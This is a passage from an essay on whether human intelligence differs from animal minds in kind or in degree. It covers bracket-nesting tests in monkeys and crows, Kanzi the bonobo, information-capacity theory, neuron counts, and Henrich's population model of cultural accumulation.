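Early tests of recursion in animals used sequences of sounds in which several syllables of one type came before an equal number of another. Animals could pass by comparing the numbers, without matching any syllable with its partner. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, avoided this problem by using brackets, which come in visibly matching pairs. Their subjects learned to touch brackets on a screen in nested orders such as { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The researchers then showed them ( ) and [ ] together for the first time. A subject who had grasped the nesting should touch them in the order ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ].

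American adults and children tended to choose nested orders, as did adults from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. The monkeys chose nested orders more often than crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] only after training on two further lists. Jessica Cantlon, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University that humans think this way "spontaneously" whereas other primates can learn it "to some degree".

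In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with two carrion crows. The birds pecked four brackets in order, and had to reach 70% accuracy on both training lists before the test began. On test trials they received a reward whatever order they chose, so the reward could not teach them the answer. The table compares their choices with random pecking, which would produce each of the first three patterns 2 times in 24, because four brackets allow 24 orders and each of these patterns covers two of them.

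| Pattern | Example | Crows' choices (212 trials) | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | ( [ ] ) | 80 | 18 |
| Crossed | ( [ ) ] | 38 | 18 |
| One pair after the other | [ ] | 17 | 18 |
| Any other order | ( ] [ ) | 77 | 159 |

The crows chose nested orders about as often as the children had, and more often than the monkeys had before their extra training. Liao and colleagues rejected two explanations based on memorisation. Crows that had memorised only which bracket follows which should have favoured one pair after the other, and crows that had memorised only that opening brackets come first should have chosen nested and crossed orders equally often.

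However, the two habits together would produce a nested order without the crow representing one pair as being inside another. During training, the crows always pecked two opening brackets first, then the partner of the second. A crow that follows both habits will peck "(", then "[", then its partner "]", and finally the only bracket left, ")".

In a further experiment, the crows had to peck three pairs of brackets. They chose a nested order on 579 of 1,343 test trials, although random pecking would almost never produce one, and a crossed order on about 1%. Some trials combined pairs that had occupied the same position in training, so memorised positions conflicted. The crows nested the brackets on 266 of 863 such trials, against 313 of 482 trials without a conflict. Liao and colleagues regard the crows' success on the conflicting trials as compelling evidence of recursion. But a crow that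 combines the two habits would also nest the brackets on many of those trials, though less often than when positions do not conflict, so the result does not distinguish between the explanations.

The bracket experiments count against the claim that only humans can produce nested sequences. They are weaker evidence about Merge, because brackets have no meaning and joining two of them does not make a unit with a meaning of its own. Penn and colleagues could also reply that the animals learned a visible pattern, since a bracket and its partner look alike. They had already distinguished patterns that can be seen or heard from rules such as noun, verb, noun, where no visible or audible feature marks a word as a noun. They made this distinction about tamarin monkeys, which can tell syllables in the pattern AAB from syllables in the pattern ABB.

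### Apes that grew up with language

If apes lack only the right upbringing, raising them with language should close much of the gap. Researchers came closest to raising an ape this way with Kanzi, a bonobo who heard spoken English from infancy and learned lexigrams, symbols on a board that stand for words. In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) compared him at age eight with Alia, a two-year-old girl who had also grown up with English and lexigrams. The two shared a caretaker, and nobody had trained either to understand speech.

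The researchers gave Kanzi and Alia spoken instructions, many of which were new and probably could not be guessed from habit. In a review of the study, *Toward granting linguistic competence to apes*, Sundberg (1996) reported that Kanzi's comprehension developed similarly to Alia's and that in many cases he performed better than she did. Kanzi had six more years of practice than Alia, but the results are still strong evidence that an ape can learn to understand novel sentences without drills.

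Kanzi and Alia differed much more in what they produced. Kanzi's utterances averaged 1.15 words or symbols, so most were a single symbol, and they did not get longer during the study. Alia's grew from an average of 1.91 to 3.19. According to the blog post *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?* by Linguistic Discovery, Kanzi used no function words, such as "the" or "of", and no word endings. He used the symbol for "strawberry" to name the fruit, to ask for some, and to ask to go where strawberries grew, so his listeners had to work out which he meant.

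Apes' symbol combinations develop in some ways. Gillespie-Lynch (2011) studied a bonobo, a chimpanzee and a child who had learned symbols, and found that all three at first relied on what their conversation partners had just said to produce new combinations, but constructed them more independently with age.

Cantlon and Piantadosi report that Kanzi also had trouble understanding phrases that join two nouns with "and". A mind without Merge would make this sort of error, because a listener has to treat "the ball and the box" as one unit to know that the verb applies to both. But a listener who forgot one of the nouns would make the same mistake. Cantlon and Piantadosi favour an explanation like this, in which apes have the same kind of mind as humans but less information capacity.

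### Combined calls in the wild

The natural calls of apes may also show the beginnings of grammar. Two 2025 papers, one on wild bonobos and one on wild chimpanzees, reported that these apes combine calls in ways that suggest compositionality. A phrase is compositional if its meaning comes from the meanings of its parts and their order, as with "red ball". If the reports are right, apes have an ability that many linguists had thought unique to humans.

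Anna Jon-And and Johan Lind dispute this conclusion in *Why do humans have language and other animals apparently don't?* (2025), republished by the Genetic Literacy Project. They accept that apes combine calls but argue that human compositionality is also productive, meaning that people can apply it to new words. A child who learns the invented word "wug" can immediately say "wugs" without having heard it. Nobody has seen an ape do something comparable with calls.

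The objection rests on a real difference between what apes and humans have been seen to do, but that difference is weaker evidence about what apes *can* do. The "wug" test works because an experimenter teaches the child a new word, and nobody can easily teach a wild bonobo a new call and then see how the bonobo combines it. Captive apes that use lexigrams are a fairer comparison, and Kanzi's short utterances give some support to Jon-And and Lind.

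They suggest that apes lack exact memory for order. In one experiment, bonobos including Kanzi had not learned to distinguish yellow followed by blue from blue followed by yellow after 2,400 trials. An animal with that difficulty would struggle to tell "killer wug" from "wug killer", let alone work out a grammar. But crows can learn to peck six brackets in a fixed order on more than 60% of trials, which is surprising if no other animal represents order exactly. The tasks may differ in how they use memory, since the brackets appear on the screen together and the colours appear one after another.

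### What a decisive test would need

In a decisive test, the right answer would have to depend on the roles things play rather than on how they look, so that an animal could not succeed by judging variety or matching features. Penn and colleagues proposed several such tests, partly in answer to Wasserman's complaint that they had not said what evidence would change their minds. In one, an animal watches a person open a box by pushing three buttons in the order 2-1-3. The animal then gets a different box, which opens only if the animal pulls out three bolts in the same order. The buttons and bolts look different and require different movements, but the solution is analogous. One success could be luck, so the animal would have to solve many such problems, each with a different relation and each on the first attempt.

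The equivalent test for recursion uses sequences nested more deeply than any in training. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, gave human adults this test and used their errors and the pauses between responses to infer how they stored the sequences. A person might store a sequence like a stack of plates, where the last item in is the first out, which naturally reproduces nested orders, or like a queue, where the first in is the first out, which naturally reproduces crossed ones. The adults learned both orders but found crossed sequences easier, so a preference for nesting is not a reliable sign of a human-like mind. The same measurements could help to show whether crows and monkeys use nesting or a pair of simpler habits.

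Apes and children also need comparable experience. Researchers would need to give the apes years of practice with symbols before testing them, and to test the children without explaining the task in words.

The hardest requirement is to show that an animal lacks the ability itself, rather than enough memory to use it. Researchers can't rule out a memory limit just by making the puzzle smaller, because even the simplest comparison of two relations involves four things, two in each relation. They could instead give the same animal a task that requires keeping track of four things but not comparing relations. If it passed that task and still failed the relational one, however much experience it had, a missing ability would be the better explanation.

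## Can a difference of degree produce a difference of kind?

If other animals have all the basic abilities that humans have, but too little memory to get far with them, then humans did not need a new mental component to develop general intelligence. It would still be puzzling that apes have no algebra or legal codes, not even simple ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that a gradual increase in information capacity brought whole classes of pattern within reach, much as steady heating eventually makes water boil. If they are right, humans crossed a threshold in what they could do, although the underlying mechanism changed only by degree.

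### The theory and its predictions

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans inherit more information capacity than other primates do, and that all human abilities draw on it. Information capacity is the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reason that improving one ability alone would achieve little. Better social reasoning, for example, is no use unless its conclusions reach the systems that learn and remember.

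Their main complaint about rival theories is that each explains only its own territory. An instinct for grammar might explain language, but it does not explain tools or mathematics. A theorist could combine several instincts, but could then add another whenever humans turned out to be good at something else, and such a theory predicts very little. Cantlon and Piantadosi make three predictions of their own:

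1. Other species will partly succeed at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human ability.
2. Humans will do measurably better than other species on simple tests of learning and memory.
3. Small increases in capacity will sometimes produce abilities that look entirely new.

Animals have partial success with tools. In the tube-trap task, an animal has to use a probe to get an object out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Rooks and chimpanzees that have learned to solve one tube can solve similar ones, but not tubes that look quite different. Children generalise broadly by the age of four or five. Most animal tool use also involves one object acting on another, such as a stone on a nut, whereas people often use one tool to make another, which they then use on something else.

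These results fit the theory but do little to distinguish it from its rivals, because Penn and colleagues, who think that humans have a special ability, also expect animals to succeed at simple versions of many tasks. The gaps between species on simple tests of learning and memory are better evidence, because an instinct for grammar would not help anyone learn which wooden block hides the food. But those gaps show only that humans have more capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi rely mostly on examples from computation to support the further claim that more capacity could produce something that looks like a new ability.

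### How memory limits the patterns a learner can find

Their simplest example is the sequence ABAB. Suppose a learner can hold only three items at a time. After seeing ABA, it knows that the first item has come back, but the sequence might continue with B or C, or end there. Only the fourth item shows that the pair AB has occurred twice, and by then the learner has forgotten the first A. A learner with room for four items can compare the first pair with the second, extract the rule "repeat the pair", and apply it to CDCD.

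The number four depends on how the learner describes the pattern, though. It could instead notice that each new item matches the one two places back, a rule that needs room for only three items and also works for CDCD. The same kind of rule needs more room when the repeating unit is longer, as in ABCABC. Memory therefore still limits which patterns the learner can find, but the limit is not one fixed number.

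Cantlon and Piantadosi made the idea more general with a computer model of an ideal learner. The model looks for a short program that reproduces a sequence, and it builds programs from a handful of operations, such as pairing two things or repeating something. For abbabbabb, it might find:

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

This program joins two b's, puts an a in front of them, and repeats the result three times. A learner that finds it can continue the sequence indefinitely. But unless a program is shorter than the sequence, the learner may as well memorise the sequence. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared the length of every possible sequence with the length of the shortest program that produces it. They generally found programs shorter than the sequence only once the learner could use more than four or five items.

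We can see why by counting each operation, letter and number in a program as one unit:

| Sequence | Items | Program | Units | Is the program shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 3 | repeat(a, 3) | 3 | No |
| aaaa | 4 | repeat(a, 4) | 3 | Yes |
| abab | 4 | repeat(pair(a, b), 2) | 5 | No |
| ababab | 6 | repeat(pair(a, b), 3) | 5 | Yes |
| abbabbabb | 9 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3) | 7 | Yes |

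Counted this way, ABAB takes fewer units to memorise than to describe, and describing a repeated pair takes fewer units only from the third repetition. If the learner had a single operation meaning "say this pair twice", ABAB would take three units and the learner would find the pattern at once. Such choices hardly matter for sequences of a thousand items, but they largely decide the result for sequences of four or five. The simulation is good evidence that finding patterns takes some minimum amount of memory, but much weaker evidence about what that minimum is in a real brain.

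Cantlon and Piantadosi also look for the effect in children. They report that children can typically handle relations with one term at age one, two terms at age two, three at age five and four at age eleven. Elsewhere they suggest that children become able to handle rules across four items between the ages of three and five, which is hard to reconcile with their reaching four terms only at eleven.

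Their better evidence comes from false-belief tasks, in which a child has to work out what somebody wrongly believes. In one study of children aged three to five, the capacity to combine relations, measured with tasks that had nothing to do with other minds, explained 80% of the age-related variation in scores. This suggests that a general capacity matters, even though children usually start to pass at around five, which can look like the arrival of a new ability. Vocabulary and experience also grow with age, however, and could account for some of the same variation.

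### The theorem about memory and languages

Computer scientists have proved that more memory can make a sharp difference to which formal languages a machine can recognise. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises it if it can determine, for any string, whether the string belongs to the set.

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine can recognise with a fixed amount of memory, however long the string. One example is the set of strings that repeat ab, such as abab and ababab. The machine only has to remember whether an a or a b should come next. The set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb, is not regular, because the machine has to count the a's and no fixed amount of memory is enough for every possible number. Nested sentences and brackets pose a similar problem, because each opening element needs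 a partner later.

The theorem appears in University of Waterloo's *Sublogarithmic Space*, a set of lecture notes. Let *s*(*n*) be the most working memory that a machine uses on any input of length *n*. The input itself does not count towards this total, and the machine can reread it as often as it likes. The theorem says:

If *s*(*n*) / log(log *n*) → 0 as *n* → ∞, the machine recognises only regular languages.

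The function log(log *n*) grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 4 when the input has 65,536 symbols and only 6 when the input has about 18 quintillion. A machine whose memory grows more slowly than this can recognise no more than a machine with fixed memory.

The proof starts with the shortest string, of length *n*, on which the machine uses *m* cells of memory. Each boundary between neighbouring symbols has a list of the memory's states at the moments when the reading head crosses it. With *m* cells, the memory has a limited number of states, and a machine that eventually stops can't cross the same boundary twice in the same direction in the same state. The number of possible lists is therefore limited too, and grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ᵐ. If the string were longer than that, several boundaries would have identical lists, and cutting out the stretch between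 two of them would give a shorter string on which the machine still uses *m* cells. This is impossible because the original string was the shortest, so *m* must be at least on the order of log(log *n*).

Cantlon and Piantadosi describe this result as a "quantum jump", in which a small increase in memory produces a qualitatively different ability. The jump is real, but it has little bearing on apes and humans, because the theorem concerns how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit. A brain's memory, whatever its size, does not grow with the input, so in strict terms a chimpanzee and a human can both recognise only regular languages.

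The theorem also does not show that a little extra memory is enough for nesting. In an example from the Waterloo notes, a machine with log(log *n*) memory recognises strings that list all the binary numbers of a given length in order, such as 00#01#10#11. It can do this because it only has to compare neighbouring numbers digit by digit. Checking a string like aaabbb with a counter takes memory on the order of log *n*. For 18 quintillion symbols, that is about 64 bits, compared with 6 for log(log *n*).

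Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a second result, the space hierarchy theorem, which says that machines with faster-growing memory can solve more problems. Adding a second memory tape does not expand the set of problems a machine can solve. This contrast supports their emphasis on capacity over design, but the theorem describes a long series of steps rather than one threshold.

The theorem is more relevant to people who can write, because paper gives them memory that grows as needed. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe writing as a form of information capacity outside the head. If the line at log(log *n*) applies to humans at all, it separates people with paper from people without it, whose brains may be identical.

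### Is the human brain an enlarged primate brain?

Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument requires a biological change that could plausibly raise capacity everywhere at once, and they suggest an increase in neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size.

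A rodent species with ten times as many brain neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as large, but among primates the same increase makes the brain only 10 or 11 times as large. So a chimpanzee's brain may well contain many more neurons than a cow's, though both weigh about 400 grams.

The most obvious objection to the theory is that elephants and whales have larger brains than humans but do not build cities. The elephant's brain is two to three times as large as a human's, and some whales' brains are four to six times as large. Counting neurons in the cortex, the outer layer that supports most complex thought, partly answers the objection. The whole-brain figures below and the elephant's cortical figure come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the cortical figures for primates come from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal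 Region*.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and it has slightly fewer neurons in its cortex than a chimpanzee. Whales are a harder case. Herculano-Houzel conjectured in 2013, without a count, that a very large whale brain might contain fewer neurons than a gorilla's. A whale with more cortical neurons than a person would show that the number of neurons alone is not enough for general intelligence.

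The behavioural evidence on elephants is also unclear. Cantlon and Piantadosi list them with apes and dolphins among the animals best at holding back a habitual response. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* (Nautilus), Herculano-Houzel raises the possibility that African elephants have too few prefrontal neurons to solve such self-control tasks.

*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, with the same types of cell in the same proportions. How humans acquired the extra neurons is better understood than what those neurons do. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. One phase of division in the cells that produce neurons lasts about 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 in chimpanzee tissue.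 Small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth could therefore have had a large effect on the number of neurons.

Herculano-Houzel's counts do not fully match the theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi often say that humans have greater neural density, but she finds that primate cortex grows almost in proportion to its number of neurons, so density changes little with size. Cantlon and Piantadosi also attribute the success of crows to a neural density similar to that of primates. But a small, dense brain can still contain few neurons, so the theory needs to specify whether density or the number of neurons determines capacity.

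### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex helps people plan and control their impulses. If it grew much faster than the rest of the brain as humans evolved, the change was less general than the theory suggests. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the region contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. "It is remarkable, but it is not exceptional," Herculano-Houzel, who directed the study, told Neuroscience News about the human brain.

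Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*. They compared the prefrontal cortex with areas it works with, such as the primary visual cortex, and found that it was larger in great apes and humans than the trend in other primates would predict.

Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. Some researchers count all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* uses this boundary and finds 7.6% of human cortical neurons in front of it. Smaers and colleagues object that the human prefrontal cortex extends further back than the chimpanzee's, so the boundary leaves out more of it in humans. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann drew his boundaries from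 the structure of the tissue. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that, by his figures, the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. His boundaries are more appropriate, but the data set Smaers and colleagues took from him covers only nine species, and the chimpanzee is the only great ape.

The two sides also measured different things. A region can take up more space without containing a larger share of the neurons, for example if its neurons have more branches and connections. Smaers and colleagues describe human prefrontal neurons as unusually branched, so both results could be partly right.

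Cantlon and Piantadosi's account allows for some extra prefrontal growth. They argue that when the brain produces neurons for longer before birth, the front of the cortex tends to gain the most, so evolution could have enlarged the prefrontal cortex as a side effect of selecting for more neurons overall. Smaers and colleagues date one episode of prefrontal expansion to the common ancestors of great apes and humans, 15 to 19 million years ago, which suggests that the growth did not begin with humans.

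### Can anyone measure capacity?

If researchers infer capacity from how fast a species learns, they can't then use capacity to explain how fast it learns. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure and suggest several methods. In one, the learner sees a sequence such as abbacabbacabbac and predicts the next letter. Its accuracy shows how much information about the pattern it has absorbed, and researchers could use the same procedure with learners of any age or species. Another is to follow a learning curve until it flattens, because the errors that remain help to separate poor motivation from slow learning.

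These measurements are still scores on learning tasks, but they would support the theory if results on one task predicted results on very different ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi, however, expect the measurements to vary. Two species might have the same capacity for simple visual features but different capacities for recognising objects, and social interactions and tools might make different demands. The more capacity varies, the less reason there is to speak of a single global capacity. Existing estimates differ widely. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons, yet humans can repeat a series of only six locations, compared with three or four for baboons.

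Language complicates the measurement further, because people compress information as they take it in. Someone who knows the word "aunt" does not have to think through the family relations behind it. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that symbols increase capacity in any species, which would explain why chimpanzees trained with symbols do better on relational tests. But without an independent measure of capacity, the theory could also have explained a failure on those tests as the result of low capacity.

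Neuron counts are the best candidate for such a measure because we can get them without testing an animal's abilities, but their variation among people is a problem. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies put the average number of cortical neurons in humans at 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion, and within each study some people had about twice as many as others or more. Humans also have about twice as many as other great apes. If doubling the neurons turned an ape's mind into a human one, we might expect a twofold difference between two people to matter enormously.

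Cantlon and Piantadosi say they make no argument about differences within a species, which may have other causes. That limit is reasonable, and some of the variation may be measurement error. But it means the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because something else must allow a person with relatively few neurons to learn a language when no ape does.

### Could greater capacity be a new mechanism?

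An improvement in every ability can still come from a new mechanism. Humans might have gained a new way to move information between parts of the brain, which would show up on tests as higher capacity in everything. The theory would then be right that no single ability made humans generally intelligent, but wrong that the change was only one of degree.

Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that human infants appear to start with the same abilities as other young primates, including a sense of number, an understanding of objects and a tendency to follow another's gaze. They also see no genetic evidence for circuits devoted to language or to understanding other minds, whereas evolution can easily change the number of neurons. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right that the differences are a matter of degree, and that they "lead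 to differences in the kind".

This reply works against the idea of a new component devoted to one ability, but it is weaker against a change in the brain's general wiring, which infants' shared starting abilities might not reveal. Smaers and colleagues describe how growth could cause such a change. When a brain region grows unusually large, its fibres may reach areas that the same region does not connect to in other species, or displace existing connections. The region then has more influence over the rest of the brain. If this happened in human ancestors, gradual growth produced new wiring, so there was a threshold in the brain's mechanism as well as in its effects.

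## Did human culture pass a threshold, and how quickly?

Neither a new mental component nor a larger brain explains why people 100,000 years ago, whose brains were about as large as ours, built no cities and did no algebra. Their descendants did both without any comparable change in the brain, so much of what separates modern humans from other apes must come from knowledge that earlier generations left behind.

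Biologists use "culture" for behaviour that members of a group learn from one another. Culture is cumulative when it improves over generations because learners build on earlier discoveries. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that even dinner forks and paper clips went through a succession of poorer designs. Preparing bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is harder to work out. Extensive leaching and toasting make it edible, but cyanide is harmful in the long run even in amounts too small to taste. A cook who left out a step would notice nothing wrong at dinner, so one person would find it very hard to discover the recipe alone.

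Groups also lose knowledge, because learners copy imperfectly and experts die. If a group loses skills faster than it improves them, its culture stays simple, however clever its members are. A small change in either rate could reverse this and let skills build up for thousands of years. Human culture may have crossed a threshold of this kind, where a small change has a large effect.

### When improvement outpaces loss

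Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out where that balance lies. Suppose that *N* people are learning to make bone-tipped arrows, and that all of them copy the most skilled person in the group. Most will end up worse than that person, and *α* measures how far below the most common result lies. Learners also make different things of the same demonstration, and *β* measures how widely their results spread. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, so a few learners do much better than the rest through luck or experiment. The change in average skill then follows in three steps:

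1. The best of *N* people is, on average, *β* ln *N* above the group's average, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody exceptional.
2. The people who copy that person end up, on average, *α* − 0.577*β* below them. The 0.577 appears because the average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577*β* above its most common value.
3. The change in the group's average is the gain in step 1 minus the loss in step 2:

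Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows if this is positive, which requires:

*N* > *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table shows how many learners a group needs to keep skills of different difficulty from declining, and what happens if the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000.

| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners (in units of *β*) | Change with 1,000 learners |
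|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. At a difficulty of 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person they copied. With a hundred learners, about nine generations in ten would produce nobody better than the previous best, and the skill would decline.

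Everybody in the model has the same kind of mind, so culture can start or stop accumulating without any change in the brain. But each skill has its own population threshold, so there is no single population size at which culture as a whole starts to accumulate. When a group shrinks, its hardest skills should decay while its simple ones continue to improve.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tool than Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, he writes, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs, and had no boomerangs, nets, fishhooks or spear-throwers.

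They appear to have had some of these skills and lost them. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that simpler skills survive.

There were about 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact. Henrich leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which leaves 800 to 1,000 learners per skill. According to the table, a group that size would keep skills with a difficulty of 7 but lose those with a difficulty of 8. However, Henrich had no measurements of *α* or *β* for real tools and hoped experimental archaeologists would supply them.

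Some archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave up tools and fishing because they did not need them in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar climate further from the equator and had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

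*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) made the strongest critique. It reports that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took a few simple actions, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. If a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first, Tasmanians should have lost these skills before they stopped making bone points.

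The two sides disagree about the canoes, which Henrich describes as crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull. The evidence for fishing is also uncertain, because one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich says his argument holds even if Tasmanians never fished, since their failure to take up fishing would be just as puzzling. But in that case, fishing would not be an example of a lost skill.

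Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everybody copies the best person. In many small societies children learn crafts mainly from their parents, and the link between population and skill disappears in simulations where they learn only from parents or copy whatever is most common. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply that people usually learn from their parents and then update if they see somebody do better. Henrich's original paper had covered this case. If learners copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, he found:

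Δ*z* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same. This result assumes that children copy their parents with no loss on average. If copying parents loses as much as copying anyone else, the number needed becomes *e*^((*α*/*β* − 0.577)/*p*). At a difficulty of 7, with half of all learning from parents, the requirement rises from 616 learners to about 380,000. The dispute over who learns from whom therefore matters more to the model than the reply suggests.

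The comparative evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside some other influence on culture. Two of these, on 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and on 45 food-producing groups around the world, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six found no effect of population size, and most of them pointed to environmental risk instead. Henrich and colleagues answer that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census doesn't measure because neighbouring groups may share a great deal. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since researchers rarely know how much contact groups had.

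Laboratory experiments support the model more directly. Henrich and colleagues report that when volunteers learn unfamiliar tasks, the size of the group and the connections within it affect how much skill accumulates. This shows that the mechanism can work. For real populations, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still calls the link between population and toolkits "highly debated" and says it may hold better for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

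### How accurately do learners copy?

A group can also keep more of its skills by copying them more accurately. In 2012 Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland modelled a group that gained new cultural traits by inventing them, modifying old ones or combining two, and lost traits when it failed to pass them on. Small improvements in copying accuracy were enough to make culture accumulate. Modifying and combining traits mattered less, and the rate of invention hardly mattered.

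Accuracy has a large effect because small improvements in it can make a trait last much longer. A trait with a 90% chance of surviving each generation lasts ten generations on average, and one with a 99% chance lasts a hundred. People therefore have ten times as long to improve the second trait or combine it with something else. A species that became slightly better at imitating or teaching could end up with a very different culture, even without becoming much more inventive.

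Accurate copying is not enough, though. Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, describe a study that fitted simulations to 44 years of house finch songs and estimated that the birds copied with more than 99.9% fidelity. Yet house finches have not turned their songs into anything like human music. A tradition that learners copy almost perfectly may stay the same.

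Animals may also have little reason to improve what they learn. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) held a competition between 51 programs that controlled learners in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. In each round, a learner could try something new, copy another learner, refine a behaviour it already had, or use one to earn a payoff. The programs competed for survival, and the successful ones spent little time learning and learned mostly by copying.

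Refining a behaviour raised its payoff but was not generally worthwhile, because it used up a round the learner could have spent earning, and others could then copy the result. Programs that refined only under certain conditions did best while behaviour was still improving. Once behaviours were highly refined, programs that simply copied did well. This suggests that cumulative culture is hard to start and, once started, favours people who copy without asking why, who would also be the least likely to leave a step out of a manioc recipe.

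### Do other animals accumulate culture?

The Japanese primatologist Kinji Imanishi argued in 1952 that monkeys have culture (Hansen and Fuentes, 2026, *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science*). His colleagues watched the habit of washing sweet potatoes spread through the macaques of Koshima island. Most Western researchers adopted a similar view only in the early 2000s. There is now good evidence of culture in many species. Whiten and Rutz describe humpback whales that smack the water with their tails to corral fish. One or two whales did this at first, and 26 years later 241 of 653 identified whales had done it. The habit spread along social ties, so the whales probably learned it from one another.

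It is harder to show that animals can learn something they could not have worked out alone. In an experiment that Whiten and Rutz describe, chimpanzees had access to a box that released food after a two-step procedure, and none opened it unaided. Researchers then taught a chimpanzee from one group to open it one way and a chimpanzee from another group to open it a different way. Each method spread through its own group, and then to a second and a third group that could watch. Two groups with no trained chimpanzee never opened the box.

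Bumblebees can do something similar. In 2024 Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bees a box that they could open only by pushing aside one tab, for no reward, and then another. Bees without a trained companion never opened it, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. Yet a third of the bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

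These experiments show that animals can pass on behaviour that their companions do not invent, but not that animals add to it, since humans designed the procedures and taught them to the first animal. To count as cumulative in the ordinary sense, a behaviour also has to improve over generations.

Homing pigeons come closest to meeting that test. A pigeon that flies home repeatedly from the same place settles on its own route, which is usually longer than necessary. Researchers flew pigeons in pairs and kept replacing the more experienced bird with a naive one. The routes became more efficient with each generation of birds, whereas single birds and fixed pairs showed no such improvement.

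The improvement may not require much intelligence. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (Dalmaijer, 2024) simulated pairs of birds that followed four rules: head roughly for home, stay near your partner, follow remembered landmarks and avoid sharp turns. Each pair made 60 journeys, with one bird replaced every 12. A route's score was the straight-line distance divided by the distance flown, so a perfect route scored 1. With the settings that produced the most improvement, the score rose by about 0.09 per generation with replacement and hardly at all without it. A naive bird has no remembered route, so it tends to drift towards home and pulls its partner slightly closer to the straight line. The next bird then memorises the better route.

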